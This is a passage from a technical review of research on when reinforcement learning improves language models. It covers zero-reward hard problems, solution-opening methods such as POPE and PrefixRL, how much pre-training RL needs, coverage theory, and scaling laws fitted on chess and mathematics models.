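- Progress rewards work in a similar way, but a different model writes the continuations. Prakash and Buvanesh used helpers that could solve 65% or 85% of the stars, which gave plenty of non-zero scores. The model being trained nevertheless ended up repeating characters, possibly because the helpers worked too differently from it.
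- Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning rewards the model for getting at least one of several answers right. When nearly every answer fails, it weights the failures so heavily that training becomes unstable.

All four solved stars with three branches of three points, where the model started with a success rate of about 20%. So the implementations worked, but on the large stars they had no occasional successes to learn from.

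Training with Dr. GRPO taught the model to solve the large stars once half of the training set consisted of stars with five branches of five points. Adding smaller stars wasn't always enough. When the added stars had two long branches, the model learned to check two branches and stop. When they had five branches of two points, it learned to look up the answer in the list without searching. Mixing all four kinds worked, so a developer doesn't need to know in advance which easy questions will help.

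The 65% helper's RL training had used only the five-by-five stars, so the skill carried over directly. With a mixed training set, the model also learns from questions in order of difficulty, because the hard ones contribute nothing until practice on the easier ones leads to a first success. A curriculum, in which the developer sorts the questions from easy to hard, creates this order deliberately and avoids wasting early rollouts on the hard questions.

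In ordinary mathematics, easier problems can do harm. Qu and colleagues trained on 256 of their hard problems, either alone or together with easier ones that the model solved about 30% of the time:

| Training set | Hard problems, pass@1 | Hard problems, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No RL | 0.6% | 7.4% | 48.1% |
| Hard only | 13.6% | 32.9% | 49.6% |
| Hard + 256 easy | 8.2% | 23.8% | 57.2% |
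| Hard + 1,000 easy | 2.2% | 25.1% | 61.9% |

The easy problems improved the score on AIME, whose questions are closer to them in difficulty, but held back progress on the hard ones. Qu and colleagues attribute this to interference between questions, which favours those that already earn rewards. The first row also shows that a model can fail a problem 128 times and still have a pass rate above zero. Fresh samples solved some of the hard problems, which is why RL could start on the hard set alone.

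The disagreement probably comes from how closely the easy questions resemble the hard ones. The same procedure solves a small star and a large one, whereas two competition problems may have nothing in common. Qu and colleagues tested this by training on one hard problem and one easy problem at a time. A closely related easy problem slightly sped up learning on the hard one. An equally easy but unrelated problem made learning slower than training on the hard problem alone.

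### Starting the model partway through a solution

Qu and colleagues propose POPE, a method that gives the model the opening of a human-written solution and asks it to continue. For each hard problem, they looked for the shortest opening from which the model succeeded at least once. Half of the training set consisted of problems with these openings, and the other half consisted of the same problems without them. They rewarded the continuations as in ordinary RL and never trained the model to imitate the human text.

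When tested without help, the model trained with help had a pass@1 of 15.5% and a pass@16 of 42.5% on the hard problems, compared with 13.6% and 32.9% for ordinary RL. Help during training also protected against interference from easy problems. With 1,000 easy problems in the training mix, pass@1 was 14.0% with help and 2.2% without it.

Practice with help can improve unaided answers. Suppose that a solution needs two insights and the model finds each one independently 1% of the time, so its pass rate is one in 10,000. If the model is given an opening that contains the first insight, its pass rate rises to 1%, which is high enough for RL to work. Once training has made the second insight nearly certain, the unaided pass rate is also about 1%, a hundred times what it was, and RL can start on the first insight.

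This works only if the model's own attempts sometimes reach a point like the one where the help ended. Qu and colleagues think that going back over earlier steps makes this more likely, because a model that restates and checks the opening also practises the steps that lead to that point. When they told the model not to repeat any of the opening, it did better with help and worse without it, as this explanation predicts.

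The opening can come from the model's own rare successes instead of from a person. In *Reuse your FLOPs*, Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) chose 1,000 problems that a version of Llama 3.1-8B had not solved in 512 attempts, and kept sampling until it had solved each one once. They then cut each solution at three random points, between 40% and 80% of the way through, and trained on the resulting openings together with the original problems. The developer needs to find each success only once and can reuse it throughout training.

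This method, PrefixRL, reached a given training reward with half the compute of the best alternative, SFT on the same solutions followed by RL. This counts the compute used for the initial sampling. Its final accuracy on the original training problems was 45 percentage points higher.

Training only on problems with openings also improved performance on the same problems without them, although this took longer when all the openings were long. On one problem, about 90% of the model's answers at first used a theorem that many of the openings mentioned. During training it shifted to an approach it had first used less than 2% of the time, so it wasn't simply memorising the openings. Its answers without openings changed in the same way. Setlur and colleagues take this as evidence that answers with and without openings share internal representations, so the benefit isn't limited to the model writing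 a new beginning and then completing it with an ending it has practised.

*Beacon* (2026), which trains models to use tools on images, provides help only when all eight unaided answers are wrong. A stronger model then writes a hint that doesn't contain the answer, and the model being trained tries again. The update leaves the hint out of the input, so training reinforces the successful answer as a response to the original question.

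### Raising the pass rate before RL

SFT can train the model on complete solutions before RL begins. In a blog post about the star experiments, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) report that SFT on a stronger model's successful answers helped with the large stars. They warn that during later RL, the model's answers tend to stay close to the kind in the SFT data.

The source of the solutions matters a great deal. When Qu and colleagues used SFT on complete human solutions to their hard problems, pass@1 on those problems was only 2.0%, and on AIME 2025 it fell from 48.1% to 33.9%. RL after this SFT solved virtually no more of the hard problems than RL alone. Human solutions are written in a very different style from the model's own reasoning, and imitating them disrupted reasoning that already worked. The same solutions helped in POPE, where the model read part of them but didn't have to copy them.

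Even training on the model's own solutions can cause problems if there are too few of them. Setlur and colleagues found that SFT on one success per problem raised pass@1 but made the model's answers much less varied. After about 100 RL updates, pass@64 was falling. A larger and more varied set of solutions should reduce the problem, but it takes more compute to collect. Mid-training can raise pass rates across a whole subject instead of on chosen questions.

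### Cheaper search or outside information

Allocating rollouts unevenly and using heavier weights make better use of the successes that a model produces by itself. So does PrefixRL when the openings come from the model's own answers. These methods can make learning from a rare success usefully more efficient, but the model still has to produce that success first.

Human solutions, hints from a stronger model and SFT on the stronger model's answers all give the model being trained outside information, so it doesn't have to find its first correct answer unaided. PrefixRL can also use outside information. Solution openings written by a Qwen model worked about as well for Llama as Llama's own, and they took less compute to collect. Easier questions don't provide solutions to the hard question, and they help only if the model can solve some of them and they exercise the skills that the hard question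 needs.

If the pass rate is effectively zero and no related question earns a reward, RL needs outside information to get started, such as the opening of a solution. Qu and colleagues expect an opening to be insufficient when the model lacks the knowledge to follow it. The developer would then have to teach that knowledge directly.

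## How early in pre-training can reinforcement learning start to work?

Most of a model's knowledge comes from pre-training, so early in pre-training it must know too little for RL to help. Bansal and colleagues looked for the point at which RL starts to work. They pre-trained a model with 1 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, saved checkpoints along the way, and ran GRPO directly on them. For comparison, they trained the same checkpoints with SFT on one written solution per question, and with SFT followed by RL on the same questions. They continued every run until accuracy levelled off, so the results show how accurate each method can make a given checkpoint, not how quickly it gets there.

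### Grade-school mathematics

After pre-training on 4 billion tokens, a fifth of the Chinchilla-recommended amount for its size, the base model solved about 2% of GSM8K problems on the first attempt. RL raised this to about 18%. Learning the answer format probably explains little of the gain, because the base model had eight worked examples in its prompt and the RL-trained model had none.

By 10 billion tokens of pre-training, RL alone gave a higher pass@1 than SFT and about the same as SFT followed by RL, even though RL alone used no written solutions. SFT did better with more solutions per question. When trained on all the solutions in the dataset, about 23 per question, it beat RL on pass@8 and pass@32.

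The 18% is the best result of four runs. An earlier web version of the study, *RL Excursions during Pretraining* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, 2026), reports that between 4 and 10 billion tokens the outcome depended heavily on the random seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices, and that some runs barely improved on the base model.

A shortage of correct answers doesn't fully explain these failures. At 4 billion tokens, a successful run and a failed one earned nearly the same reward on the training questions. On new questions from the same dataset, the failed run's reward reached only 0.1, the amount the checker gives for correct formatting. The team suspects that such runs memorise answers or learn superficial patterns. RL can work from 4 billion tokens, but in these experiments it became reliable only at about 10 billion.

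### Harder problems and the right text

On the competition problems in MATH, RL alone raised scores by 5 to 10 points, but they stayed below the scores from both SFT and SFT followed by RL. The gap remained as pre-training continued to 50 billion tokens. For the ICML 2026 conference version, Bansal and colleagues therefore pre-trained two more models from scratch, one with more parameters and one with extra text that was heavy in mathematics and reasoning.

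| Parameters | Pre-training tokens | FLOPs by the 6NT formula | Gain from RL on MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 50 billion | 3.0 × 10^20 | Too small to match SFT |
| 4 billion | 50 billion | 12 × 10^20 | No larger |
| 1 billion | 60 billion | 3.6 × 10^20 | Much larger, enough to match SFT |

The 4-billion-parameter model scored higher before and after RL, but RL added no more to its score than to the smaller model's. The extra 10 billion tokens helped more and took far less compute.

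Those tokens roughly doubled the amount of mathematics in pre-training, and more than a billion of them were worked solutions to MATH-style problems. The experiment didn't include a run with 10 billion extra tokens of general text, so it doesn't strictly separate content from quantity. But quantity alone is an unlikely explanation, because the original model had already gone from 4 to 50 billion tokens without closing the gap. The result for model size is less certain, because the larger model was trained on 12.5 tokens per parameter, fewer than the Chinchilla rule recommends, and longer training might have helped it.

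Across checkpoints and pre-training runs, models with a higher pass@k before RL generally had a higher pass@k afterwards. Bansal and colleagues suggest using the base model's pass@k as a low-compute test of whether RL will work. Some of this correlation is expected, because a model that starts higher can finish higher even if RL improves every model by the same amount. The base model's pass@k is a better predictor of the final score than of how much RL will add.

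Early RL left scores on six non-mathematical benchmarks almost unchanged, while SFT lowered them by 4 to 8 points on average. At every checkpoint, averaging an RL update and an SFT update at each step gave the highest pass@32 of any method that used one solution per question, although pass@1 was lower than with RL or SFT alone.

All of this evidence comes from small models and a pre-training mix that was 20% mathematics, far more than in ordinary web text. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* follows a 1-billion-parameter model over 200 billion tokens, but every checkpoint goes through SFT before RL, so the experiment can't show when RL without SFT becomes possible.

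### What pre-training has to include

When a model is pre-trained on ordinary text, nobody knows exactly which skills it has had the chance to learn. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this uncertainty by generating all the training data themselves. Each maths problem is a short story about quantities, such as the numbers of animals in several zoos, and takes 2 to 20 arithmetic operations to solve. The number of operations sets the difficulty, and the setting can change to a school or a film festival without changing the arithmetic. They pre-trained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of these problems and, in tests, counted an answer as correct only if every step was right.

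In the main experiment, pre-training covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. Given 128 attempts, the base model solved nearly all of these, some problems with 11 to 14 operations, and almost none with 15 to 20. Zhang and colleagues then ran RL on about 200,000 problems from one difficulty range at a time. Training on 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 in that range and on the harder problems, by up to 42 points. The reward hardly rose when the training problems had 17 to 20 operations, because the model almost never solved one. It also hardly rose on problems the model had already mastered.

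They call the productive range the model's "edge of competence". They recommend training on questions that the model usually fails on the first attempt but solves within many attempts, and reselecting the questions as the model improves.

Another experiment tested how much pre-training data about a new setting a model needs before RL can extend its skills there. Pre-training included problems of every length about zoos, but only two-operation problems about schools. Half of the RL problems were about schools and had up to 20 operations. When school problems made up 0% or 0.1% of the pre-training data, the model did not learn to solve longer ones through RL. At 1%, it learned to solve even those with 20 operations.

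One per cent of 10 billion tokens is 100 million tokens, and the experiment doesn't show whether the percentage or the number of tokens matters. A much larger corpus might contain enough examples at a far lower percentage. The kind of example matters too, since a few complete solutions helped more than the same amount of practice with the basic steps. In a separate test, school problems again made up 0.1% of pre-training but included every length from 2 to 20 operations. The model then did well on school problems after RL, even when RL used only zoo problems.

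Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, found a more extreme case of this in three small language models. Some checkpoints could perform every basic skill reliably but didn't improve with RL on tasks that combined the skills, because they never produced a complete solution. After a modest amount of supervised training on combined tasks, RL brought large gains.

Past a certain point, adding difficult problems to pre-training also reduces the gain from RL. Zhang and colleagues varied the share of pre-training problems near the top of the 2-to-10-operation range, then ran the same RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations. Accuracy after RL kept rising with that share, but the gain from RL was largest at a share of 20%, where RL added more than 22 points to pass@128 on problems with 15 to 20 operations. The gain was smaller at higher shares.

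### Mid-training as preparation

Mid-training can move the edge of competence before RL begins. Zhang and colleagues took a model pre-trained on problems with 2 to 10 operations and split a fixed amount of compute between mid-training and RL. Both stages used mostly problems with 11 to 14 operations. The model had the highest pass@1 on those problems when a fifth of the compute went to RL. It did best on problems with 15 to 20 operations when four fifths went to RL. On these longer problems, a combination of the two stages beat RL alone by 10.8%.

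Mid-training's advantage over RL alone depended on the compute budget. RL alone reached the highest pass@128 on the hardest problems when total compute was equivalent to at least 8.4 billion mid-training tokens. With that much compute, RL found by sampling the kind of solutions that mid-training had supplied in writing.

There is less evidence from realistic tasks. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) compares a model with mid-training to one without it on repairing real software. After SFT, the mid-trained model was about two points ahead, and it kept that lead through 20 GRPO updates. Both models stayed close to their SFT scores, so the test shows only that the lead lasts through the start of RL.

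### Coverage, and why equal loss can mislead

Pre-training minimises loss, but whether RL can start depends on coverage, the probability that the model gives to good answers, including rare ones. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define coverage by comparing the model with the source of its training text. Draw a question x and an answer y from that source. Let π_D(y | x) be the answer's probability in the source and π(y | x) its probability under the model. For any number s,

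Cov(s) = P[π_D(y | x) / π(y | x) ≥ s]

Cov(s) is the share of the source's answers that the model makes at least s times less likely than the source does, so lower is better. If a developer samples about s answers to each question and keeps the best, Cov(s) is roughly how far those best answers fall short of the source's.

Apart from a constant, the loss on whole answers is the average of the logarithm of the same ratio, and an average can hide a few very large values. Suppose that the source contains exactly one answer to each question, always correct, and compare two imaginary models:

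| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 10% on every question | 100% on three quarters, 0.01% on the rest |
| Average loss per answer | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| pass@1 | 10% | 75% |
| Cov(100) | 0% | 25% |
| Groups of 32 with both right and wrong answers | 97% | 0.1% |

Model A is the better starting point for RL because, in nearly all of model B's groups, every attempt gets the same reward. This is true even though the two models have the same loss and B is far better on the first attempt.

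Chen, Huang and colleagues saw a milder form of this when they trained models to find paths in graphs. The loss improved steadily, but coverage sometimes got worse. Coverage also predicted pass@k better than loss did when k was large, so the checkpoint with the lowest loss was not always the best to sample from.

Their main result is more encouraging. They find that next-token prediction improves coverage faster than one would expect from the loss, and they call this the coverage principle. For example, suppose that one answer in a thousand is of a rare kind, and a training set of 500 answers contains none. The model that fits this set best gives the rare kind a probability of zero. Its expected loss is then infinite, even though it still covers 99.9% of answers.

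For general models, with D training examples, they prove a bound of the form

Cov(s) ≲ fine complexity/(D log s) + coarse complexity/D

The complexities measure how many distinguishable models training has to choose from, under a strict or a loose standard for telling them apart. As s grows, the first term shrinks. The second can shrink too, because the standard gets looser. The bound doesn't explicitly depend on answer length, whereas the gap between the model's loss and the lowest possible loss, summed over a whole answer, can grow in proportion to length.

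The proof uses the logarithm in the loss. If the model makes a training answer s times too unlikely, that answer adds about log s to the loss. A model with many such answers would fit the data worse than the true source does, so it couldn't be the best fit.

The theorem assumes that some available model matches the source exactly and that training finds the best fit, which real optimisers may not do. In a simplified linear model, the team shows that ordinary gradient descent can produce poor coverage of long answers, and that rescaling the gradients removes the dependence on length. The source must also contain good answers to the questions that RL will use. Otherwise, a model can cover its training text perfectly and still be a poor starting point for RL. This is consistent with the gains on MATH from adding mathematical text.

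### What the base model contributes to exploration

A cleverer algorithm might make up for poor coverage by searching for good answers instead of waiting for them. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, studied what such a search could achieve. They measure coverage with a single number,

C = the largest value of π*(y | x)/π_base(y | x)

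where π_base is the base model and π* is the best model under a KL penalty. C is roughly the number of answers the base model must generate before a good one turns up by chance. With a very weak penalty, the ratio for a question with pass rate p is about 1/p. Because C is a maximum, the worst-covered question determines it.

Foster and colleagues separate the cost of checking answers from the cost of generating them. An algorithm that deliberately tries informative answers can succeed with a modest number of checks, even if coverage is poor. But any algorithm in their framework must generate at least about

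min(C, e^(r/β))

answers, where r is the largest possible reward and β is the strength of the KL penalty. The second quantity matters when the penalty is strong, because π* then stays close to the base model and there is less to find. Their own algorithm, SpannerSampling, needs few checks, and its computing cost grows only as a power of C. It uses the base model's samples to narrow the search to plausible answers.

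In this theory, pre-training mainly saves computation. That matters most when checking answers takes a lot of time or money, as with human judges or slow experiments. Mathematics problems with known answers take almost no computation to check, so poor coverage mainly increases the computation needed to generate answers.

These guarantees apply to a simplified model in which training adjusts only the weights on a fixed set of features. But *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) shows that when rewards depend only on the final answer, even the number of checks must, in the worst case, grow exponentially for RL to improve much on the base model. The number of checks stays manageable for answers that the base model already gives a reasonable probability.

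Feedback or restarts partway through an answer could ease the problem. Under further assumptions, Foster and colleagues replace the coverage of whole answers with the coverage of single tokens. If a solution needs ten choices and the model makes each correctly 10% of the time, it finds the solution about once in 10 billion attempts. An algorithm that explored each choice separately would need only about ten attempts per choice.

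Good coverage at the start doesn't guarantee success either. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) constructs a case in which the base model covers good answers well (C is at most 6), but coverage gets worse during policy-gradient training even as the average reward rises. Closing the last part of the gap to the best possible reward then takes an exponential number of updates, with or without a KL penalty.

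### Amplifying rare step-by-step solutions

If the base model occasionally produces good solutions, RL can make them common in few rounds. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) prove this for the parity problem, where the input is a list of numbers, each +1 or −1, and the answer is their product. A fraction q of the training examples show the running product after each number, and the rest give only the final answer.

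Working out the product step by step is easy to learn, but jumping straight to the answer is extremely hard. After pre-training, the model therefore gives a long, correct solution with probability q and otherwise makes a short guess, which is right half of the time. Each round of RL keeps the correct answers and trains the model to reproduce them. The share of long solutions among the correct answers is

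q/(q + (1−q)/2) = 2q/(1+q)

so the odds of a long solution, q/(1−q), double in every round. Once the share passes one third, a model that always picks the most likely next token writes out the steps and gets every answer right. Starting from odds of q/(1−q), the number of rounds this takes grows only with log((1−q)/q). If 1% of the training examples are long, six rounds are enough. If 0.01% are, it takes 13.

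The odds double each round because guesses succeed 50% of the time. If guesses succeeded with probability g, each round would multiply the odds by 1/g, so amplification would be faster on tasks where guessing rarely works. The number of rounds is logarithmic, but the total compute is not, because a round takes much more than one update. The model must first sample some long solutions, each of which takes about 1/q attempts, and then train on the selected answers until it reproduces their proportions.

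The proof uses linear models and a reward that checks every step, but transformers behaved similarly with a reward for the final answer alone. With 50 input numbers and q = 25%, a model pre-trained on about 10 million sequences still had chance accuracy when it always chose the most likely token. GRPO then quickly raised its accuracy to 100%. When GRPO started too early in pre-training, after the model had learned that some answers have many steps but before it could do those steps, the answers sometimes became longer without becoming correct.

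Tsilivis and colleagues found the same dependence on pre-training in multiplication. For 5-digit numbers with worked steps in 25% of examples, GRPO succeeded when it started from a checkpoint where the model had already made some progress on the task. For 7-digit numbers with worked steps in 10% of examples, the model didn't learn from the long solutions in any of three pre-training runs, and RL couldn't succeed.

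### A threshold or a gradual rise?

For any one question, a smooth rise in the pass rate can look like a threshold. Bansal and colleagues' main GSM8K settings allowed 32 rollouts per question in each of 10 passes through the data, or 320 in total. The chance of at least one correct answer in 320 is 9% at a fixed pass rate of 0.03% and 96% at 1%. A question therefore goes from almost useless to almost certainly useful over a limited range of pass rates, and allowing more rollouts only moves that range lower.

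Questions in a benchmark cross this range at different times, so the average score should rise gradually, which agrees with the generally steady relationship between scores before and after RL on GSM8K and MATH. In the synthetic school problems, every question depended on the same missing knowledge, so they all became learnable together. That would produce the sharp change between 0.1% and 1% exposure, although Zhang and colleagues tested no levels in between. The jump at one third in the parity problem comes instead from always choosing the most likely token. When the model samples at random, its accuracy is (1+q)/2, which rises smoothly.

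The number of pre-training tokens needed before RL starts to work varies by task. On GSM8K, 4 billion tokens were enough, of which 20%, or about 800 million, were mathematics. On MATH, RL alone still trailed SFT after more than ten times as many tokens. A model trained on a corpus with little mathematics would probably need far more text to reach the same point. Sampling a checkpoint's answers to questions from the target task is therefore a better test of its readiness for RL than counting its training tokens. Sampling answers to new questions during RL can also reveal runs in which the model earns rewards without learning to solve such questions.

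## How does more pre-training change the gains from reinforcement learning?

Once a model is ready for RL, further pre-training could increase the gains by giving RL more correct answers to reinforce, or reduce them by leaving fewer mistakes to fix. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* tests this with 36 RL runs on small chess-playing models. Checkpoints with more pre-training reached higher scores after RL, and on puzzles of medium difficulty they also gained more from each tenfold increase in RL compute. On easy puzzles, the best checkpoints soon ran out of room to improve.

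### Why chess?

With ordinary language models, this experiment would mean pre-training many models and running RL on each, which few researchers can afford. It would also be hard to know what the models had learned from the pre-training text. Chess avoids both problems because models with a few million parameters can learn to play, a program can check every move, and people have recorded enormous numbers of games.

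The chess models went through the same three stages as many language models:

1. In pre-training, they learned to predict the next token in games that people played on the website Lichess in 2022. Each move takes four tokens: the piece, its starting square, its destination, and a marker for special cases such as castling or checkmate.
2. In SFT, they learned to reason before answering. Each of 33,000 puzzles came with several possible continuations of the game, written entirely as moves, followed by the best of them.
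3. In RL, they practised on puzzles with GRPO in groups of eight. A rollout earned a reward of 1 if every move was correct and 0 otherwise.

The team removed every game that passed through a puzzle position, so the models could not have memorised those positions in pre-training. They pre-trained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, on about 200 million to 52 billion tokens. They then ran RL on 36 checkpoints of four sizes (20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters), for 1,000 to 5,000 updates each.

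### The S-shaped curve of RL performance

During RL, a model's score tends to follow an S-shaped curve against the logarithm of compute. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours studying this curve and described it with the formula

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^γ)

R(C) is the average pass rate on held-out questions after an amount C of RL compute, R₀ is the pass rate before RL, and A is the ceiling the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and γ sets the curve's steepness. If R₀ is 0.2, A is 0.6 and γ is 1, the pass rate is 0.24 at a tenth of C_mid, 0.40 at C_mid and 0.56 at ten times C_mid. Another tenfold increase in compute adds only 0.03.

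Khatri and colleagues fitted the formula to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run on an 8-billion-parameter model, and the fitted curve closely predicted the next 50,000. The ceiling depends partly on the RL method. In an early version of their method, using higher numerical precision in the model's last layer raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

The ceiling also depends on the model. Llama 4 Scout, a larger model, had a higher ceiling and outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model using a sixth as much RL compute. But the formula describes one model at a time, and Khatri and colleagues left the effect of pre-training compute to future work.

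### A law that joins the two stages

Most of the chess runs stopped before the curve flattened, so they couldn't show where the ceiling was. The team therefore used a straight line, which is a good approximation to any short stretch of the S-curve. They let the height and slope of the line depend on pre-training:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

R is pass@1 on the test puzzles, and C is the RL compute in FLOPs. C_ref is a fixed reference amount of 10^20 FLOPs. When C equals C_ref, the second term is zero, so f(L) is the score at that amount of RL compute. It depends only on L, the pre-training loss on held-out human games. The slope g(N, T) is the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute and depends on the number of parameters N and pre-training tokens T.

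Pre-training loss predicted the level very well. The rank correlation between loss and score was −0.93 with the reference set at 10^16 FLOPs and −0.99 at 10^20. A correlation of −1 would mean that every checkpoint with a lower loss scored higher. The team fitted the curved relationship with an exponential. Apart from a small constant, lowering the loss by 0.05 nearly doubles the predicted score.

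The slope was harder to predict. Its correlation with log₁₀ T was 0.84. The best fit used both tokens and parameters:

g(N, T) = a + b log₁₀ T + c log₁₀ N

The coefficient for tokens, b, was about twice the one for parameters, c. When the team refitted the law with one model size left out at a time, b stayed between 0.016 and 0.019. Pre-training on ten times as many tokens therefore adds nearly 2 percentage points to the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute.

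An example with invented numbers shows how the two terms combine. Take three checkpoints of the same model and set the reference at 10^18 FLOPs. The scores at the reference are 20%, 30% and 35%, and the slope rises by 2 points for every tenfold increase in tokens:

| Pre-training tokens | Slope per tenfold RL compute | Score at 10^17 FLOPs | At 10^18 | At 10^19 | At 10^20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
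| 1 billion | 4 points | 16% | 20% | 24% | 28% |
| 10 billion | 6 points | 24% | 30% | 36% | 42% |
| 100 billion | 8 points | 27% | 35% | 43% | 51% |

The second checkpoint starts 8 points ahead of the first and finishes 14 points ahead. The first would need more than 300 times as much RL compute as the second to reach 30%.

The slope rises by the same amount from each row of the table to the next, although the first step takes 9 billion extra tokens and the second takes 90 billion. Extra pre-training still improves RL, but each further improvement of the same size takes ten times as much text. The team writes in the abstract that the slope improves "approximately linearly with the pretraining tokens", but the fit is linear in the logarithm of tokens. If the slope were linear in tokens themselves, the third checkpoint would gain 26 points per tenfold increase in RL compute instead of 8.

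### Are the higher level and the steeper slope separate effects?

The S-curve has its own slope at every point. Per tenfold increase in compute, it is

slope = γ ln(10) × (R − R₀)(A − R)/(A − R₀)

The slope is close to zero when the score is near its starting value (R₀) or its ceiling (A), and highest halfway between them. If R₀ is 0, A is 1 and γ is 0.5, the slope is about 10 points at a score of 10% or 90%, and 29 points at a score of 50%.

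That explains the exception on easy puzzles. The 200- and 680-million-parameter models quickly approached their ceilings on these puzzles, so their slopes were low despite extensive pre-training. The team therefore fitted the law only to puzzles of medium difficulty, where most models still had room to improve. On any fixed test, more pre-training would probably raise the slope at first and lower it later.

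The formula also suggests that the level and the slope may not be separate benefits. If pre-training only raised the ceiling and the starting score were near zero, doubling the ceiling would double both the score and the slope at every amount of RL compute. The team could estimate ceilings only for the 20-million-parameter model, whose runs were long enough to flatten. Across ten checkpoints, the ceilings ranged from 12% to 47%, and checkpoints with lower loss generally had higher ones. A rising ceiling could therefore account for much of both effects.

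It is also unclear whether the slope depends on the number of tokens or on how good the model has become. For a given model size, more tokens also mean a lower loss, and loss alone predicted the slope reasonably well on puzzles of medium difficulty. Tokens and parameters together predicted it more reliably across difficulty levels, so the team chose them, but this doesn't show that the number of tokens determines the slope.

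Loss predicted scores after RL better than scores before it. On the medium-difficulty puzzles, the fitted curve explained 70% of the variation in pass@1 after SFT, compared with 98% at the reference amount of RL compute. For the SFT models, loss also predicted pass@16 better than pass@1. Lower loss probably first makes models more likely to produce correct answers somewhere among many attempts, and RL then trains them to give some of those answers on the first attempt. This is consistent with the earlier example of two models with equal loss and very different coverage. The chess models' losses are comparable because they all learned from similar games, which may not be true of models trained on different text.

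### How well the law predicts new runs

The team tested the law by predicting each run's scores from the other 35 runs. The typical error was 1 percentage point when they used the run's measured pre-training loss, and 2 points when they had to predict the loss as well. These errors are small, but a 2-point error is larger than the entire improvement in some runs.

Predicting results for an unseen model size is harder, especially for a larger one. When all runs of one size were left out, the error was 1.3 to 1.7 points for the three smaller sizes and 4.8 points for the largest. The team also ran RL on four checkpoints of two new sizes, with 32 and 410 million parameters. In all four cases, the level and the slope were higher than predicted. The law may therefore underestimate results for larger models, though four runs are too few to tell.

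The 20-million-parameter model's score at the reference RL compute of 10^20 FLOPs is also uncertain. By the team's formula, even the longest RL run on this model would have used less than 10^19 FLOPs if every answer had been the maximum length. The score comes from extending the straight line at least tenfold beyond the data, and the real curve might have flattened by then.

SFT also complicates the comparison. A single 200-million-parameter model wrote the continuations for all the SFT data, so the weaker checkpoints learned from a better model's output, which may have narrowed the differences between checkpoints. SFT also used longer sequences than pre-training, and the team mistakenly left out the adjustment they had planned for this. Applying it improved SFT results, particularly for the smaller models, so the mistake may have exaggerated the measured effect of model size.

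Qu points to earlier experiments in which checkpoints with higher accuracy after SFT sometimes ended up with lower accuracy after identical RL. Pass@k at large k predicted accuracy after RL much better than SFT accuracy did.

### Does the pattern hold for mathematics?

To test whether the pattern holds outside chess, the team pre-trained a language model with about 1 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, 70% of them from a collection of mathematical web pages. They took 14 checkpoints between 10 and 200 billion tokens. They trained each checkpoint on 5 billion more tokens while lowering the learning rate, then applied SFT on about 860,000 worked solutions, followed by up to 3,000 GRPO updates on mathematics problems.

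The pattern was the same on 500 held-out problems. Checkpoints with lower pre-training loss scored higher after RL. This relationship became tighter as RL compute increased, and its slope rose almost linearly with log₁₀ T.

This test supports the general pattern more strongly than it supports the formula. All the checkpoints come from one pre-training run of one model, so tokens and loss change together and the effect of model size is unknown. Most of the extra tokens were also mathematical, so later checkpoints had trained on more math, the subject of the RL questions, as well as more text overall.

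The effect sizes in chess probably don't carry over to language. When the team fitted the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues to their chess models, the exponent for tokens was 0.68, compared with about 0.28 for language. At those exponents, training on ten times the tokens removes 79% of the loss that more data can remove in chess, and about 48% in language.

### When more general text stops helping

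In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) found that extra pre-training had a much weaker effect. They trained more than 100 language models from scratch, most with 1 or 4 billion parameters, and took each one through every training stage. They pre-trained the models on up to 320 billion tokens of educational web pages. In the main comparison, every model then had the same mid-training on 42 billion tokens of mathematical text and 8 billion of general text. SFT and RL each used 100,000 mathematics questions.

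With 1 billion parameters, the models improved quickly up to 80 billion pre-training tokens and slowly after that. After SFT, accuracy by majority vote over 16 answers was 8% at 20 billion tokens, 15% at 80 billion and 17% at 320 billion. The same slowdown appeared after RL. When the models gave only their most likely answer, the scores on the mathematics tests were:

| Parameters | Pre-training tokens | After SFT | After SFT and RL | Gain from RL |
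|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 80 billion | 12.1% | 18.0% | 5.9 points |
| 1 billion | 160 billion | 12.8% | 17.5% | 4.7 points |
| 1 billion | 320 billion | 14.1% | 20.1% | 6.0 points |
| 4 billion | 80 billion | 11.3% | 15.7% | 4.4 points |
| 4 billion | 160 billion | 22.0% | 27.8% | 5.8 points |

Four times as much pre-training left the gain from RL about the same for the smaller model. The larger model gained slightly more after longer pre-training. Qi and colleagues used a fixed amount of RL in these comparisons, so they didn't measure how the gain changes with more RL.

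The chess law would predict that the score after RL improves more slowly as pre-training tokens increase, because the loss falls more and more slowly. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* offers this as an explanation for the results of Qi and colleagues. But the law can't explain a decline, and on tests outside mathematics, the 1-billion-parameter model's pass@16 after RL fell from 64.9% to 62.6% as pre-training went from 160 to 320 billion tokens.

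RL's gains grew with more pre-training in the chess study but hardly changed in Qi and colleagues' study, perhaps because the two studies added different kinds of text. In the chess study, every extra token came from chess, the game the model was later trained on with RL, and in its mathematics test most of the extra tokens came from mathematics. Qi and colleagues added general web pages while keeping the amount of mathematics in mid-training fixed.

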